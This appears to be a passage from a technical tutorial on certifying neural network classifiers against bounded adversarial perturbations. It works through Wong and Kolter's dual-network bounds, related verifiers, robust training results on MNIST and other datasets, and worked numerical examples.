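A direct implementation would start a new backward pass at every layer. The fixed slope makes this unnecessary because it turns the pass into a product of matrices. For c = I at layer i+1, the product is

ν̂_1 = −W_1ᵀ D_2 W_2ᵀ D_3 ⋯ D_i W_iᵀ,

where the diagonal matrix D_i holds the factors of layer i's neurons, as before. Moving on by one layer only adds a factor on the right. Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1 therefore keeps the product and extends it. It drops the minus sign, so the matrices it stores are the dual variables for c = −I.

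Each stored matrix has one column per neuron in the layer whose bounds are being computed. The matrix ν̂_1 has one row per input. For each earlier hidden layer m, the matrix ν_m has one row per unstable neuron, and a single row γ_m gives the effect of the biases b_m.

The algorithm starts with ν̂_1 = W_1ᵀ and γ_1 = b_1ᵀ, and sets

ℓ_2 = xᵀW_1ᵀ + b_1ᵀ − ε‖W_1ᵀ‖₁

u_2 = xᵀW_1ᵀ + b_1ᵀ + ε‖W_1ᵀ‖₁,

where the norm of a matrix here means the ℓ1 norm of each column, so there is one number per neuron. These first bounds are exact. No ReLU comes before them, and for each neuron some input in the ball reaches either end of the interval.

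The algorithm then repeats the following steps for i = 2, …, k−1:

1. Sort the neurons of layer i into inactive, active and unstable ones, and form D_i.
2. Multiply ν̂_1, every earlier ν_m and every earlier γ_m on the right by D_i W_iᵀ.
3. Store two new terms: ν_i, which consists of the rows of D_i W_iᵀ that belong to unstable neurons, and γ_i = b_iᵀ.
4. Compute ψ_i = xᵀν̂_1 + γ_1 + … + γ_i.
5. Set the bounds of the next layer:

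ℓ_{i+1} = ψ_i − ε‖ν̂_1‖₁ + Σ_{m=2}^{i} Σ_{j unstable} ℓ_{m,j}[−ν_{m,j}]₊

u_{i+1} = ψ_i + ε‖ν̂_1‖₁ − Σ_{m=2}^{i} Σ_{j unstable} ℓ_{m,j}[ν_{m,j}]₊

The two formulas in step 5 are J for c = I and −J for c = −I, with one entry per column. The input term widens the interval equally on both sides, but the penalties don't. Since ℓ is negative, an unstable neuron raises the upper bound if its entry in ν is positive and reduces the lower bound if its entry is negative.

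The last iteration of the loop bounds the class scores, but a certificate requires bounds on the margins between them. Subtracting one score's interval from another's would ignore the dependence between the two scores. A better method is to multiply the stored matrices by c = e_true − e_target before taking norms and positive parts. This works because the earlier operations are linear, and it takes one small multiplication per wrong class.

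### A third layer for the example

The earlier example had two inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons with pre-activations x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2. Now let the outputs of these neurons feed a third one, with pre-activation

h = max(x_1 + x_2, 0) + max(x_1 − x_2, 0) + 0.5,

and let the final output be max(h, 0). The first step gives both hidden neurons the bounds −2 and 2. Two rounds of the loop do the rest:

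| Quantity | Round i = 2, bounds on h | Round i = 3, bounds on max(h, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes in D_i | ½ and ½ | 3.5/(3.5 + 0.5) = 0.875 |
| ν̂_1 | (1, 0) | (0.875, 0) |
| ν_2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4375, 0.4375) |
| ν_3 | – | 0.875 |
| ψ_i | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| ε‖ν̂_1‖₁ | 1 | 0.875 |
| Penalty in the lower bound | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty in the upper bound | 2 | 2.1875 |
| Bounds | [−0.5, 3.5] | [−0.4375, 3.5] |

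The true range of h is 0.5 to 2.5, so the third neuron is always active. But its computed lower bound is −0.5, so the next round treats it as unstable and uses a slope of 0.875 instead of the correct 1.

The lower bound on max(h, 0) is then −0.4375, which is valid but looser than the obvious bound of zero. It comes from the line z = αẑ, which bounds the ReLU from below and is negative when ẑ is negative. With α = 0.875, the line equals −0.4375 at ẑ = −0.5. The triangle relaxation includes the constraint z ≥ 0, but a single sloping line cannot enforce it. If another neuron took max(h, 0) as its pre-activation, Algorithm 1 would classify that neuron as unstable too.

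Plain interval arithmetic gives a better lower bound here. Each of the first two neurons has an output between 0 and 2, so h lies between 0.5 and 4.5. Both intervals for h are valid, so their intersection, [0.5, 3.5], is also valid and would show that the neuron is stable. Algorithm 1 does not compute this intersection.

So neither method is always tighter than the other. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues note in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) that only a few pairs of relaxations have a proof that one is always tighter than the other. For most other pairs, the accepted ranking is based on experiments.

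### Comparison with naive layerwise bounds

Wong and Kolter compare the dual network with naive layerwise bounding, which gives each neuron an interval and treats all neurons in a layer as varying independently within their intervals. The two methods give the same bounds in the first hidden layer, but in experiments on deeper networks the dual network's bounds are much tighter.

For later layers, Wong and Kolter used a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs, and perturbed its inputs by up to 0.05. Because there were only two inputs, they could sample the perturbed inputs densely and so find the true range of each output.

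| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [1.81, 1.85] | [−1.33, −1.29] |
| Naive layerwise bounds | [−11.68, 13.47] | [−16.36, 11.48] |

The naive intervals are more than 600 times as wide as the true ones. The first output is larger than the second by at least 3.1, but the naive intervals overlap, so they cannot show which output is larger. The convex outer polytope stays close to the true set.

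This was a favourable case, as 0.05 was the smallest of the three radii Wong and Kolter tried on such networks. Even so, the naive intervals are wide for a reason that applies to any deep network. Suppose two neurons both have the pre-activation 5 + t, where t lies between −ε and ε, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero. Interval arithmetic gives −2ε to 2ε because it allows the first neuron to be high while the second is low. In the dual network, the two contributions of t cancel in the product W_1ᵀD_2W_2ᵀ, and the bounds are exactly zero. Interval arithmetic misses such cancellations at every layer, even when all the neurons are active and the network is linear.

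### The number of passes

Keeping track of these cancellations takes a lot of computation. The biases need only one vector per layer because, as Wong and colleagues point out, their effects can be added up. But the norm ‖ν̂_1‖₁ and the penalties contain absolute values and positive parts, which the algorithm has to take entry by entry before summing. It must therefore compute every row of ν̂_1 and of each ν_m explicitly.

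A forward pass of the basis vector e_p through the matrices D_i W_iᵀ produces the row of ν̂_1 for input p. The row for an unstable neuron comes from a similar pass that starts at the neuron's own layer. According to Wong and Kolter, these passes dominate the computation, with one for every input dimension and one for every unstable neuron. Computing the bounds with separate backward passes would require one for every neuron in the network, stable or not.

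Wong and Kolter's MNIST classifier takes images of 784 pixels. Its two convolutional layers have 16 and 32 channels, each layer halves the resolution, and a layer of 100 neurons follows. The network therefore has 16·14² + 32·7² + 100 = 4,804 ReLUs, so bounding the outputs for a single image could take up to 784 + 4,804 = 5,588 passes, compared with one for an ordinary prediction. A larger network has more unstable neurons, and each pass takes more computation. In the worst case, the total computation grows with the square of the number of hidden neurons.

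The actual number of passes depends on how many neurons are unstable. In the robustly trained MNIST classifier, few neurons were unstable in any of the three hidden layers, and about 90% of the neurons in the third layer were always inactive. Training still took about five hours on one graphics card, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

The inputs need the same number of passes however few neurons are unstable. A 224 × 224-pixel colour image would need 150,528 passes for its inputs alone. Wong and Kolter call the computation completely infeasible for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They suggested shrinking the input or an early layer, or using random projections, which Wong and colleagues later used to make the computation grow only linearly.

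Accepting looser bounds for the hidden layers also saves computation. The variant of CROWN-IBP that Jovanović and colleagues describe bounds every layer except the last with interval arithmetic and runs a full backward computation only for the final outputs. Solving a linear program for each neuron gives the tightest bounds that the triangle relaxation allows, but takes far longer.

### The same bounds by substitution

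The linear function that stands in for the network can also be built without duality, by substituting inequalities, and it gives the same bounds as Algorithm 1. Salman and colleagues set out the procedure for general activation functions. For an unstable ReLU, it uses the two lines already met:

αẑ ≤ z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), with α between 0 and 1.

To bound a neuron in layer i+1 from below, we write its pre-activation as a weighted sum of the outputs z of layer i plus a bias. We then replace the z of each unstable neuron with its lower line where the weight is positive and its upper line where the weight is negative. The result is a linear function of layer i's pre-activations ẑ_i that never exceeds the neuron's pre-activation.

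Next, substitute ẑ_i = W_{i−1}z_{i−1} + b_{i−1}, collect the coefficients, and treat the ReLUs of layer i−1 in the same way. The choice between the two lines now depends on the signs of the collected coefficients, not on those of individual weights. When the substitution reaches the input, what remains is an inequality of the form

pre-activation ≥ aᵀx′ + d, for every x′ in the ball.

The smallest value of the right-hand side is aᵀx + d − ε‖a‖₁. For the upper bound, the two lines swap roles.

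In the three-layer example with the fixed slope, the lower bound on the output takes three lines:

max(h, 0) ≥ 0.875h

0.875h = 0.875·[max(x_1 + x_2, 0) + max(x_1 − x_2, 0)] + 0.4375

0.875h ≥ 0.875·[½(x_1 + x_2) + ½(x_1 − x_2)] + 0.4375 = 0.875x_1 + 0.4375.

The last expression equals −0.4375 at x_1 = −1, which is the number in the table. For the upper bound, max(h, 0) ≤ 0.875(h + 0.5), and each of the first two ReLUs is at most ½(ẑ + 2). Together these give max(h, 0) ≤ 0.875x_1 + 2.625, which is at most 3.5.

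The two derivations agree at every step. During the substitution, the coefficient of z is −ν̂ and the coefficient of ẑ is −ν. The α that splits a weight between two multipliers in the dual is the slope of the lower line.

### Verifiers that differ only in the lower line

For an unstable ReLU, all these methods use the upper edge of the triangle as the upper line, but their lower lines differ. Fast-Lin and two other verifiers published in 2018, DeepZ and Neurify, use the fixed slope. Jovanović and colleagues treat all three as equivalent to Wong and Kolter's method, though the implementations differ. Neurify adds a search that splits the problem into cases and can return actual adversarial examples. DeepZ accounts for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, which could otherwise make a bound slightly too optimistic.

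DeepZ starts from a different idea. It describes the possible values of a layer as a zonotope, a shape obtained by adding up line segments around a centre. An unstable ReLU between parallel lines can be written as

z = αẑ − αℓ/2 − (αℓ/2)·e,

where e is a new variable between −1 and 1 that stands for the position between the lines. For the first two neurons of the example this is z = ½ẑ + ½ + ½e, so

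h = x_1 + 1.5 + ½e_1 + ½e_2.

With every variable between −1 and 1, h lies within 2 of 1.5, which again gives the interval from −0.5 to 3.5. In this form, each input contributes one variable and each unstable neuron adds another. Algorithm 1 is computationally intensive because it has to track the effect of every variable through all later layers.

Another verifier, DeepPoly, chooses between the slopes 0 and 1 as CROWN does, and the two produce the same bounds. Salman and colleagues report that they achieve better verification results than Fast-Lin and DeepZ, but this need not hold for every neuron. In the example, ℓ = −2 and u = 2 are equally far from zero, and published versions of the rule break this tie differently. Jovanović and colleagues set the slope to 0 in that case, while the paper on the Luna bound propagator sets it to 1. The choice has a large effect on the bounds for h:

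| Method | Slope of the lower lines | Bounds on h |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed slope (Wong–Kolter, Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify) | ½ | [−0.5, 3.5] |
| CROWN and DeepPoly, ties set to 0 | 0 | [0.5, 3.5] |
| CROWN and DeepPoly, ties set to 1 | 1 | [−1.5, 3.5] |
| Interval arithmetic | – | [0.5, 4.5] |
| True range | – | [0.5, 2.5] |

With slope 0, the third neuron is correctly classified as active, so the next layer has one fewer relaxation. With slope 1, the lower bound is looser than with the fixed slope. α-CROWN can correct such a choice afterwards by improving the slopes with gradient steps.

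An adaptive slope takes more computation because each direction c needs its own pass. The stored products of Algorithm 1 therefore cannot be extended, and each layer needs its own substitution back to the input. Salman and colleagues give the resulting time as quadratic in the number of layers.

Backward substitution can stop after a few layers, before it reaches the input, and use the numerical bounds already computed for the layer where it stops. Stopping after a single layer gives interval bound propagation (IBP), which requires much less computation but discards the relationships between neurons that a longer substitution would preserve.

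### Comparing two runs of one network

In 2026, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* extended the derivation to pairs of inputs. It verifies global robustness, which means that any two inputs from a given region that differ by at most ε in each entry must produce outputs that differ by at most δ. Its linear program contains two copies of the same network, one for each input, together with bounds on the difference between corresponding neurons. The dual has three linked backward passes, one for each copy and one for the differences. The pass for the differences starts from the output direction and feeds into the other two at the ReLUs, while those two start from zero. A linear-programming solver computes the final bounds, and the method uses the dual to estimate, in constant time per neuron, which neuron's difference to split next into a positive and a negative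 case. Over five benchmarks, choosing neurons this way solved 204 problems that an initial approximation had left open, compared with 116 for choosing them at random.

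## Training classifiers to minimise the bound

The dual network can certify an image without a solver, but it certified none of the test images for the ordinary MNIST network. Training on adversarial examples doesn't fix this. In the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a network trained on PGD examples misclassifies only 2.8% of the test images under a PGD attack at ε = 0.1, but interval arithmetic cannot certify any of the test images. According to the chapter, nearly all relaxation-based bounds fail in this way on networks trained without those bounds.

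Wong and Kolter therefore made the bound itself the training objective. Their starting point is the robust optimisation problem

minimise over θ: Σ_i max_{‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x_i + Δ), y_i),

where θ stands for all the weights and biases, f_θ(x) is the vector of class scores ẑ_k, y_i is the label of training example x_i, and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's best result against the current network, and finding it exactly is as hard as exact verification.

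Training on PGD examples replaces the inner maximum with a lower bound, the loss that the attack reaches. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) argue in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that minimising this bound can move training towards parameters for which the attack works badly, because the bound there is far below the true worst loss. Minimising an upper bound moves training away from parameters for which the bound is loose, since it overestimates their worst loss.

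### The robust loss

Theorem 2 of Wong and Kolter turns the dual bounds on the margins into an upper bound on the worst loss. It makes two assumptions about L:

- Adding the same constant to every class score leaves the loss unchanged.
- The loss never falls when the score of a wrong class rises.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, meets both conditions. For scores s and label y it is log(Σ_j exp(s_j)) − s_y, and adding a constant a to every score adds a to both terms, so the loss doesn't change. The error rate also meets both conditions when written as a loss that is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Squared error fails the first condition.

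The theorem states that, for every example (x, y),

max_{‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + Δ), y) ≤ L(−J(x, g(e_y1ᵀ − I)), y).

Here g is the dual network and 1 is a vector of ones. Column j of the matrix e_y1ᵀ − I is e_y − e_j, the vector c that gives the margin between the true class and class j. J therefore has one dual bound per class, and its entry for the true class is zero because c = 0 when j = y.

To prove the theorem, let s be the scores at x + Δ for any allowed Δ. By the first assumption, we can subtract s_y from every score without changing the loss. The true class then has score 0, and each other class j has score s_j − s_y, the negative of its margin. The margin is at least J_j, so this score is at most −J_j. By the second assumption, replacing it with −J_j while the true class stays at 0 cannot lower the loss. The inequality therefore holds for every allowed Δ, including the worst one.

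With cross-entropy the bound becomes

robust loss = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−J_j)).

Suppose there are three classes and the margins at the unperturbed input are 4 and 3. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻³), about 0.07. If the dual bounds are 2 and −1, the robust loss is log(1 + e⁻² + e¹), about 1.35. The gradient of the robust loss with respect to the second bound is about 20 (e³) times as large as that with respect to the first, so training mainly raises the second bound, which is negative and therefore does not yet rule out the corresponding wrong class.

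The robust loss can exceed the true worst loss even if every J_j is exact. Each J_j allows the perturbation that is worst for class j, but an attacker has to choose a single Δ for all classes. This doesn't affect the error rate, because a negative margin against one wrong class is enough for an error.

The theorem also turns training into an ordinary minimisation, because it replaces the inner maximum with an upper bound that is an explicit function of θ. One could minimise over the slopes α at the same time, since better slopes also lower the loss. The first version of the paper wrote the problem that way, but Wong and Kolter usually used the fixed slope during training.

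### One training step

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the robust loss with respect to every weight. This requires differentiating through the activation bounds ℓ and u, which depend on the weights too. Algorithm 1 consists of matrix products, absolute values, positive parts and the quotients u/(u − ℓ), all of which standard software can differentiate automatically. Absolute values and positive parts are not differentiable at zero, but neither is the ReLU, and this causes no trouble in ordinary training.

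The bound does not jump when a neuron moves from one of the three groups to another. As ℓ rises to zero, the factor u/(u − ℓ) approaches 1, which is the factor for an active neuron. As u falls to zero, the factor approaches 0, as for an inactive neuron. The neuron's penalty ℓ[ν]₊ goes to zero in both cases.

One training step for MNIST goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 50 training images and the current value of ε.
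2. Run Algorithm 1 on each image to find the activation bounds of every layer.
3. Compute J for each of the nine wrong classes.
4. Put −J into the cross-entropy in place of the class scores, and average over the batch.
5. Backpropagate through steps 2 to 4 and update the weights.

Differentiating through step 2 matters because an early weight affects the margin through both the scores and the width of the intervals in all later layers. The gradient includes both effects, so training can reduce the margin at x slightly if doing so tightens the bounds.

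The objective has no separate term for the loss on unperturbed images. It doesn't strictly need one, since the unperturbed image is in the ball, so its loss cannot exceed the robust loss.

### Raising ε gradually

For some random initialisations, training at ε = 0.1 never converged. Wong and Kolter fixed this by starting at ε = 0.05 and raising it in equal steps to 0.1 over the first 50 of 100 passes through the data. With this schedule, every initialisation that had failed converged.

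The tutorial chapter describes such a failure in training with interval bounds. If ε has its full value from the start, the network collapses to giving all ten digits equal probability and never recovers. The formula for the robust loss suggests why. A network that ignores its input has J = 0 for every wrong class, and so a robust loss of log 10, about 2.3. At full ε, a freshly initialised network can have bounds far below zero and a much higher loss. Shrinking the weights improves all these bounds at once, so gradient descent may reach the constant network before the network learns to tell the digits apart. At a small ε, the bounds stay close to the actual margins, and the network can learn to classify first.

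In the chapter's own run, ε was at most 0.01 for the first five passes. The error on clean images fell to about 2% over those passes, but the robust error bound at ε = 0.1 stayed at 100%. The clean error jumped to 16% in the first pass at ε = 0.05. After four more passes at that value, it was below 6% and the robust error bound had fallen to 17%. Fifteen passes at ε = 0.1 then lowered the bound to 9.67%.

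### The results of 2018

Wong and Kolter first tried robust training on a toy problem. They placed 50 points in a square, at least 0.08 apart, and gave them random labels. The classifier had to give the correct label throughout a box extending 0.03 around each point. Ordinary training fitted the points but left parts of these boxes on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Robust training reached a robust error of zero, which proves that the classifier labels every box correctly throughout.

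Wong and Kolter then trained classifiers on four real datasets: MNIST, HAR (human-activity data), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). The image classifiers were convolutional networks, and the MNIST one was the network with 4,804 ReLUs described above. The HAR classifier had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons.

The table includes a second attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input entry by ε in one step, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient.

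| Dataset | ε | Training | Clean error | FGSM error | PGD error | Robust error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Standard | 1.07% | 50.01% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Robust | 1.80% | 3.93% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Standard | 9.36% | 77.98% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Robust | 21.73% | 31.25% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | Standard | 4.95% | 60.57% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
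| HAR | 0.05 | Robust | 7.80% | 21.49% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Standard | 16.01% | 62.21% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Robust | 20.38% | 33.28% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The text of the paper gives the last bound as 42.09%, which disagrees with the 40.67% in its table.

For the robust MNIST network, the true robust error is between 4.11% and 5.82%, the PGD error and the bound respectively. The range is narrower for HAR, from 21.52% to 21.90%, so an attacker can cause nearly all the error that the bound allows. On SVHN, the PGD error and the bound are almost seven percentage points apart.

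Robust training reduced accuracy on every dataset. Clean error rose by 0.73 percentage points on MNIST and more than doubled on Fashion-MNIST. Wong and Kolter saw no overfitting on Fashion-MNIST and suspected that the network was too small. They suspected the same for SVHN, where the error at the scheduled ε kept rising as ε grew. For HAR, adding layers did not help. Later work used larger networks and added CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

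In further runs on HAR, again with 500 hidden neurons, the clean error rose with ε, from 9.20% at ε = 0.05 to 15.74% at 0.1 and 47.66% at 0.25. At ε = 1, the clean error, the FGSM error and the robust error bound were all 81.80%, as one would expect from a network that gives the same answer to every input. Such a network could be certified as perfectly stable even though it is useless.

The MNIST network took five hours to train on one graphics card, down from ten hours in the first version of the paper, where 20 passes gave a clean error of 2.93% and a bound of 8.4%. Wong and Kolter described their networks as by far the largest verified at the time. Training with interval bounds later produced networks with better certified robustness. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports that, on 300 MNIST images at ε = 0.2, α,β-CROWN could certify 61.00% for a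 network trained with the Wong–Kolter bound and 87.33% for one trained with CROWN-IBP.

### Comparison with a semidefinite bound

The only comparable guarantee in early 2018 came from Raghunathan and colleagues. Their MNIST network had a clean error of 4.2% and a proof that no attack at ε = 0.1 could raise its error above 35%. The 5.82% bound is far lower, but it was for a very different network. Raghunathan and colleagues used one hidden layer of 500 neurons because their method applied only to networks with a single hidden layer.

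Their bound is the margin at x minus ε times the largest ℓ1 norm the gradient could have. To find that norm, they let the slope of each neuron take any value between 0 and 1, and relax the resulting problem to a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. The program depends on the weights but not on the image, so one program is enough for each pair of classes. The dual network computes a separate bound for every image, using the range of values each neuron can take near that image.

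For a fairer comparison, Wong and Kolter trained a network with the same 500 hidden neurons on their own bound, and Raghunathan and colleagues evaluated both networks with both methods at ε = 0.1:

| Bound used in training | PGD error | Semidefinite bound | Wong–Kolter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Wong–Kolter | 22% | 93% | 26% |

With equal architectures, the advantage shrinks to guaranteed error bounds of 26% against 35%, and the network with the better guarantee does worse against PGD. Wong and Kolter add that its clean error was also higher. Most of the reduction from 35% to 5.82% therefore comes from being able to train a deeper, convolutional network.

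Each method also proves almost nothing about the network trained with the other, although both networks resist PGD attacks fairly well. Training makes a network easy to verify by the method used in training, so when another method fails to certify it, the cause may be that method's limits more than the network's vulnerability.

*Robustra* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) changes the training objective to consider fewer perturbations. It trains two networks together, each against a relaxed set of the perturbations that fool the other, and uses a dual network for both. On the small MNIST network, this lowered the robust error bound from 43.10% to 31.42% at ε = 0.3 but raised it slightly, from 4.48% to 4.84%, at ε = 0.1.

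### Sparse filters and stable neurons

Robust training makes the filters in both convolutional layers of the MNIST network highly sparse, and some consist entirely of zeros. Wong and Kolter attribute this to the term −ε‖ν̂_1‖₁ in J, which acts as a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the weights small.

A linear classifier with two classes shows how the penalty produces exact zeros. Let the labels y_i be 1 and −1, and let w be the weights. The worst-case margin of example i is

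J_i = y_i(wᵀx_i + b) − ε‖w‖₁.

Changing the weight of pixel p changes this margin at the rate y_i x_{i,p} − ε·sign(w_p). If the average of y_i x_{i,p} over the training set, with low-J_i examples counted more heavily, lies between −ε and ε, the penalty outweighs the pixel's contribution. Gradient descent then moves the weight towards zero at a rate that doesn't fall as the weight shrinks. An ordinary squared penalty weakens near zero, so it leaves many small weights.

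The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black (value zero), so in ordinary training their weights get no gradient and keep their random initial values. Robust training removes these weights, which have no effect on clean images but let an attacker change the network's output by brightening the corner pixels.

Unlike a standard ℓ1 penalty, this one is inside the loss. Once an example has a large certified margin, its loss is almost flat, so the example does little to shrink the weights.

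In a deep network, ν̂_1 is a product of all the weight matrices and the neurons' factors, so the penalty acts on whole paths from the input to the output. A path contributes nothing if any weight on it is zero or if it passes through an inactive neuron. The other penalty, Σ ℓ[ν]₊, applies only to unstable neurons. Training can remove a neuron's term from this sum by changing its bias or incoming weights until its whole interval lies on one side of zero.

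These penalties help explain why the trained MNIST network had so few unstable neurons. Having few of them also keeps the network's bound tight. On average, more than half of the neurons in the first layer were always inactive near a given input, while in the second layer always-active neurons clearly outnumbered inactive ones. An inactive neuron contributes nothing to classification near that input, so some of the network's capacity goes unused.

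### Certificates for labelled examples

A labelled example is certified if J_j ≥ 0 for every wrong class j. Theorem 2 gives the robust error bound when L is the error rate.

Such a certificate applies to one image and one value of ε. If every training image has one, no attack within ε can succeed on the training set. For test images, robust training only makes certificates more likely, and each one must be checked separately. The 5.82% for MNIST is a proven upper bound on the error under attack for the 10,000 test images, but only an estimate for new digits, as with any test error.

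### Flagging possible attacks

The correct label is unavailable at deployment, so Wong and Kolter run the same check with the predicted class in its place. If J is non-negative for every other class, the prediction is the same everywhere within ε of the input, and the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system flags the input as possibly adversarial.

This check flags every adversarial example within ε of the original image. Suppose an attacker changes each pixel of an image x* by at most ε and obtains an image x with a different prediction. Then x* lies within ε of x, so the prediction isn't constant in the ball around x. No valid certificate for x can exist, and the system flags x. The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker found x or on whether x* resembles the training data.

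An accepted prediction can still be wrong, because the network may have misclassified the original image too. The guarantee does not cover changes larger than ε, such as rotations that change many pixel values by more than that amount. A flag does not tell the user the correct class.

False alarms have two causes. Some unaltered images lie within ε of an image that the network classifies differently, and for others the bound is too loose to rule that out. On MNIST, the robust network classifies 98.20% of the clean test images correctly but can certify the correct class for only 94.18%. It would therefore flag 4.02% of the images even though they are unaltered and correctly classified.

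*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) traces this way of building a detector to Wong and Kolter and describes the same drawback in general terms. If a detector rejects every input that has a differently classified input nearby, its accuracy on clean inputs equals the robust accuracy of the underlying classifier. With an imperfect certificate, the detector may reject even more inputs.

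In return, the detector covers a larger radius for some images. Suppose a clean image x has a certificate for its correct class at ε, and an attacker moves it by up to 2ε to x′. If the system accepts x′, the prediction is constant within ε of x′. The point halfway between x and x′ lies within ε of both, so x′ must have the same, correct prediction as x. An attack on such an image must therefore exceed 2ε to cause an unflagged error.

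An attacker who wants the system to refuse an input, rather than misclassify it, may still be able to force a flag with only a small perturbation. The certificate for x covers only the ball around x, while the check on x′ covers a ball that can reach as far as 2ε from x.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that any detector that works at distance ε yields a classifier robust at ε/2, though running that classifier may take an impractical amount of computation. Of 14 published detectors without proofs, 12 reported results that would imply classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, which gives reason to doubt those results. The numbers for certified methods agreed well. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at ε = 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

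### The largest certifiable perturbation

The largest ε that can be certified is the value at which the smallest J_j over the other classes reaches zero. This value has no simple formula, because the activation bounds, the set of unstable neurons and the slopes all change with ε.

Wong and Kolter find it with Newton's method, which follows the tangent of J at the current ε to the point where it crosses zero:

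ε_new = ε − J(ε)/J′(ε).

Automatic differentiation computes J′, and each step takes one run of Algorithm 1. Five or six steps per example were enough in the MNIST experiments. The search doesn't have to be exact, since any ε with J ≥ 0 is a valid certificate.

For the earlier network with one input and the margin max(2t, 0) − max(t, 0) + ¼, the search needs only one step. With the fixed slope, J = ¼ − ε. At the starting value ε = 0.1, J = 0.15 and J′ = −1, so the next value is ε = 0.25, where J is zero. But this network is robust for every ε, which shows that the search gives only a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example and that this limit can be far too low.

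## How far the bound falls short of the exact linear program

The earlier one-input network is robust for every ε, but the fixed slope certifies it only up to ε = ¼ and the exact linear program only up to ½. The difference between ¼ and ½ comes from the choice of slope. The failure to certify beyond ½ comes from the triangle relaxation, and no solver can certify a larger ε without changing that relaxation.

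Deeper networks lose further tightness because the linear program needs activation bounds for every hidden neuron, and those from Algorithm 1 are often wider than the ones linear programming could give. Tighter activation bounds require solving two linear programs per neuron, and better slopes require some optimisation of J. For given activation bounds, no triangle can be tightened on its own, because each is already the smallest convex region containing the graph of its ReLU.

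### Separating the three losses

In the two-neuron example, the error in the dual network's bound comes entirely from the slope, not from the triangles. Let p = max(x_1 + x_2, 0) and q = max(x_1 − x_2, 0) be the outputs of the two neurons, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The dual network's lower bound on p + q is −1. The linear program includes the constraints p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0, so its minimum is 0, which is also the true minimum.

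The dual network and the linear program both give an upper bound of 3, whatever slopes the dual network uses. The linear program reaches 3 at x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0, where both pre-activations are 1 and each triangle allows an output of 1.5. The true maximum is 2, so here the triangles cause the whole gap between the bound and the true maximum.

The activation bounds of a first hidden layer are always exact, so the remaining loss appears only when there is another layer. The third neuron of the earlier example has pre-activation h = p + q + 0.5, and Algorithm 1 bounds h between −0.5 and 3.5. Minimising and maximising h with the linear program gives 0.5 and 3.5. The lower bound of 0.5 proves that the neuron is always active, so it needs no triangle.

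An unnecessary triangle can weaken the final bound even if a solver then handles the last program exactly. Suppose that a fourth neuron has the pre-activation h + 1 and that the network's output is

max(h, 0) − max(h + 1, 0).

Since h is always positive, the output is always −1. Algorithm 1 finds that the fourth neuron is stable but treats the third as unstable, with the upper line 0.875(h + 0.5). This gives

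output ≤ 0.875(h + 0.5) − (h + 1) = −0.125h − 0.5625.

The dual network then uses h ≥ −0.5 and gives −0.5, while solving the last program exactly uses h ≥ 0.5 and gives −0.625. If the activation bounds are also exact, the third neuron's triangle disappears and the program gives −1.

| Quantity | Dual network | Exact last program, bounds from Algorithm 1 | Exact programs throughout | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
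| Lower bound on p + q | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper bound on p + q | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Upper bound on max(h, 0) − max(h + 1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.625 | −1 | −1 |

The losses are not independent. If the first two neurons had used slope 0, Algorithm 1 would have computed the bound h ≥ 0.5 and treated the third neuron as stable from the start.

### Whether the best slopes reach the program's optimum

In Theorem 1, Wong and Kolter present the maximisation of J over the slopes as the dual of the linear program, which would mean that the best slopes always reach the program's minimum. But in the proof they assume that at every unstable neuron either λ or μ + τ is zero, and this can fail at the corners of a triangle.

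For an example in which the best slopes fall short, let a third neuron have the pre-activation h = p + q − 1. Its true range is −1 to 1. Suppose an exact solver has supplied these bounds, and the task is to find the largest possible value of z = max(h, 0). The neuron's triangle is

z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, 2z ≤ h + 1.

The dual network uses only the upper edge, z ≤ ½(h + 1). It then bounds h using the upper edges of the first two triangles, which allow p + q to reach 3 and h to reach 2. This gives z ≤ 1.5. Every entry of ν̂ at the three neurons is positive, so the slopes do not affect the bound.

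The linear program gives a tighter bound, z ≤ 1, which is the true maximum and follows from adding h ≤ z to 2z ≤ h + 1. The optimum is at the corner (1, 1), and the proof uses weight 1 on both edges that meet there. The dual network uses weight ½ on the upper edge and 0 on the others.

The difference between the two proofs shows what the dual network lacks. The additional weights contribute

½(1 + h − 2z) + (z − h) = ½(1 − h),

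which is the constraint h ≤ 1 with a multiplier of ½. In general, positive weights on both the upper edge and a lower edge have the same effect as using ẑ ≤ u or ẑ ≥ ℓ directly. The triangle implies both of these constraints, but the dual network has no multiplier for them.

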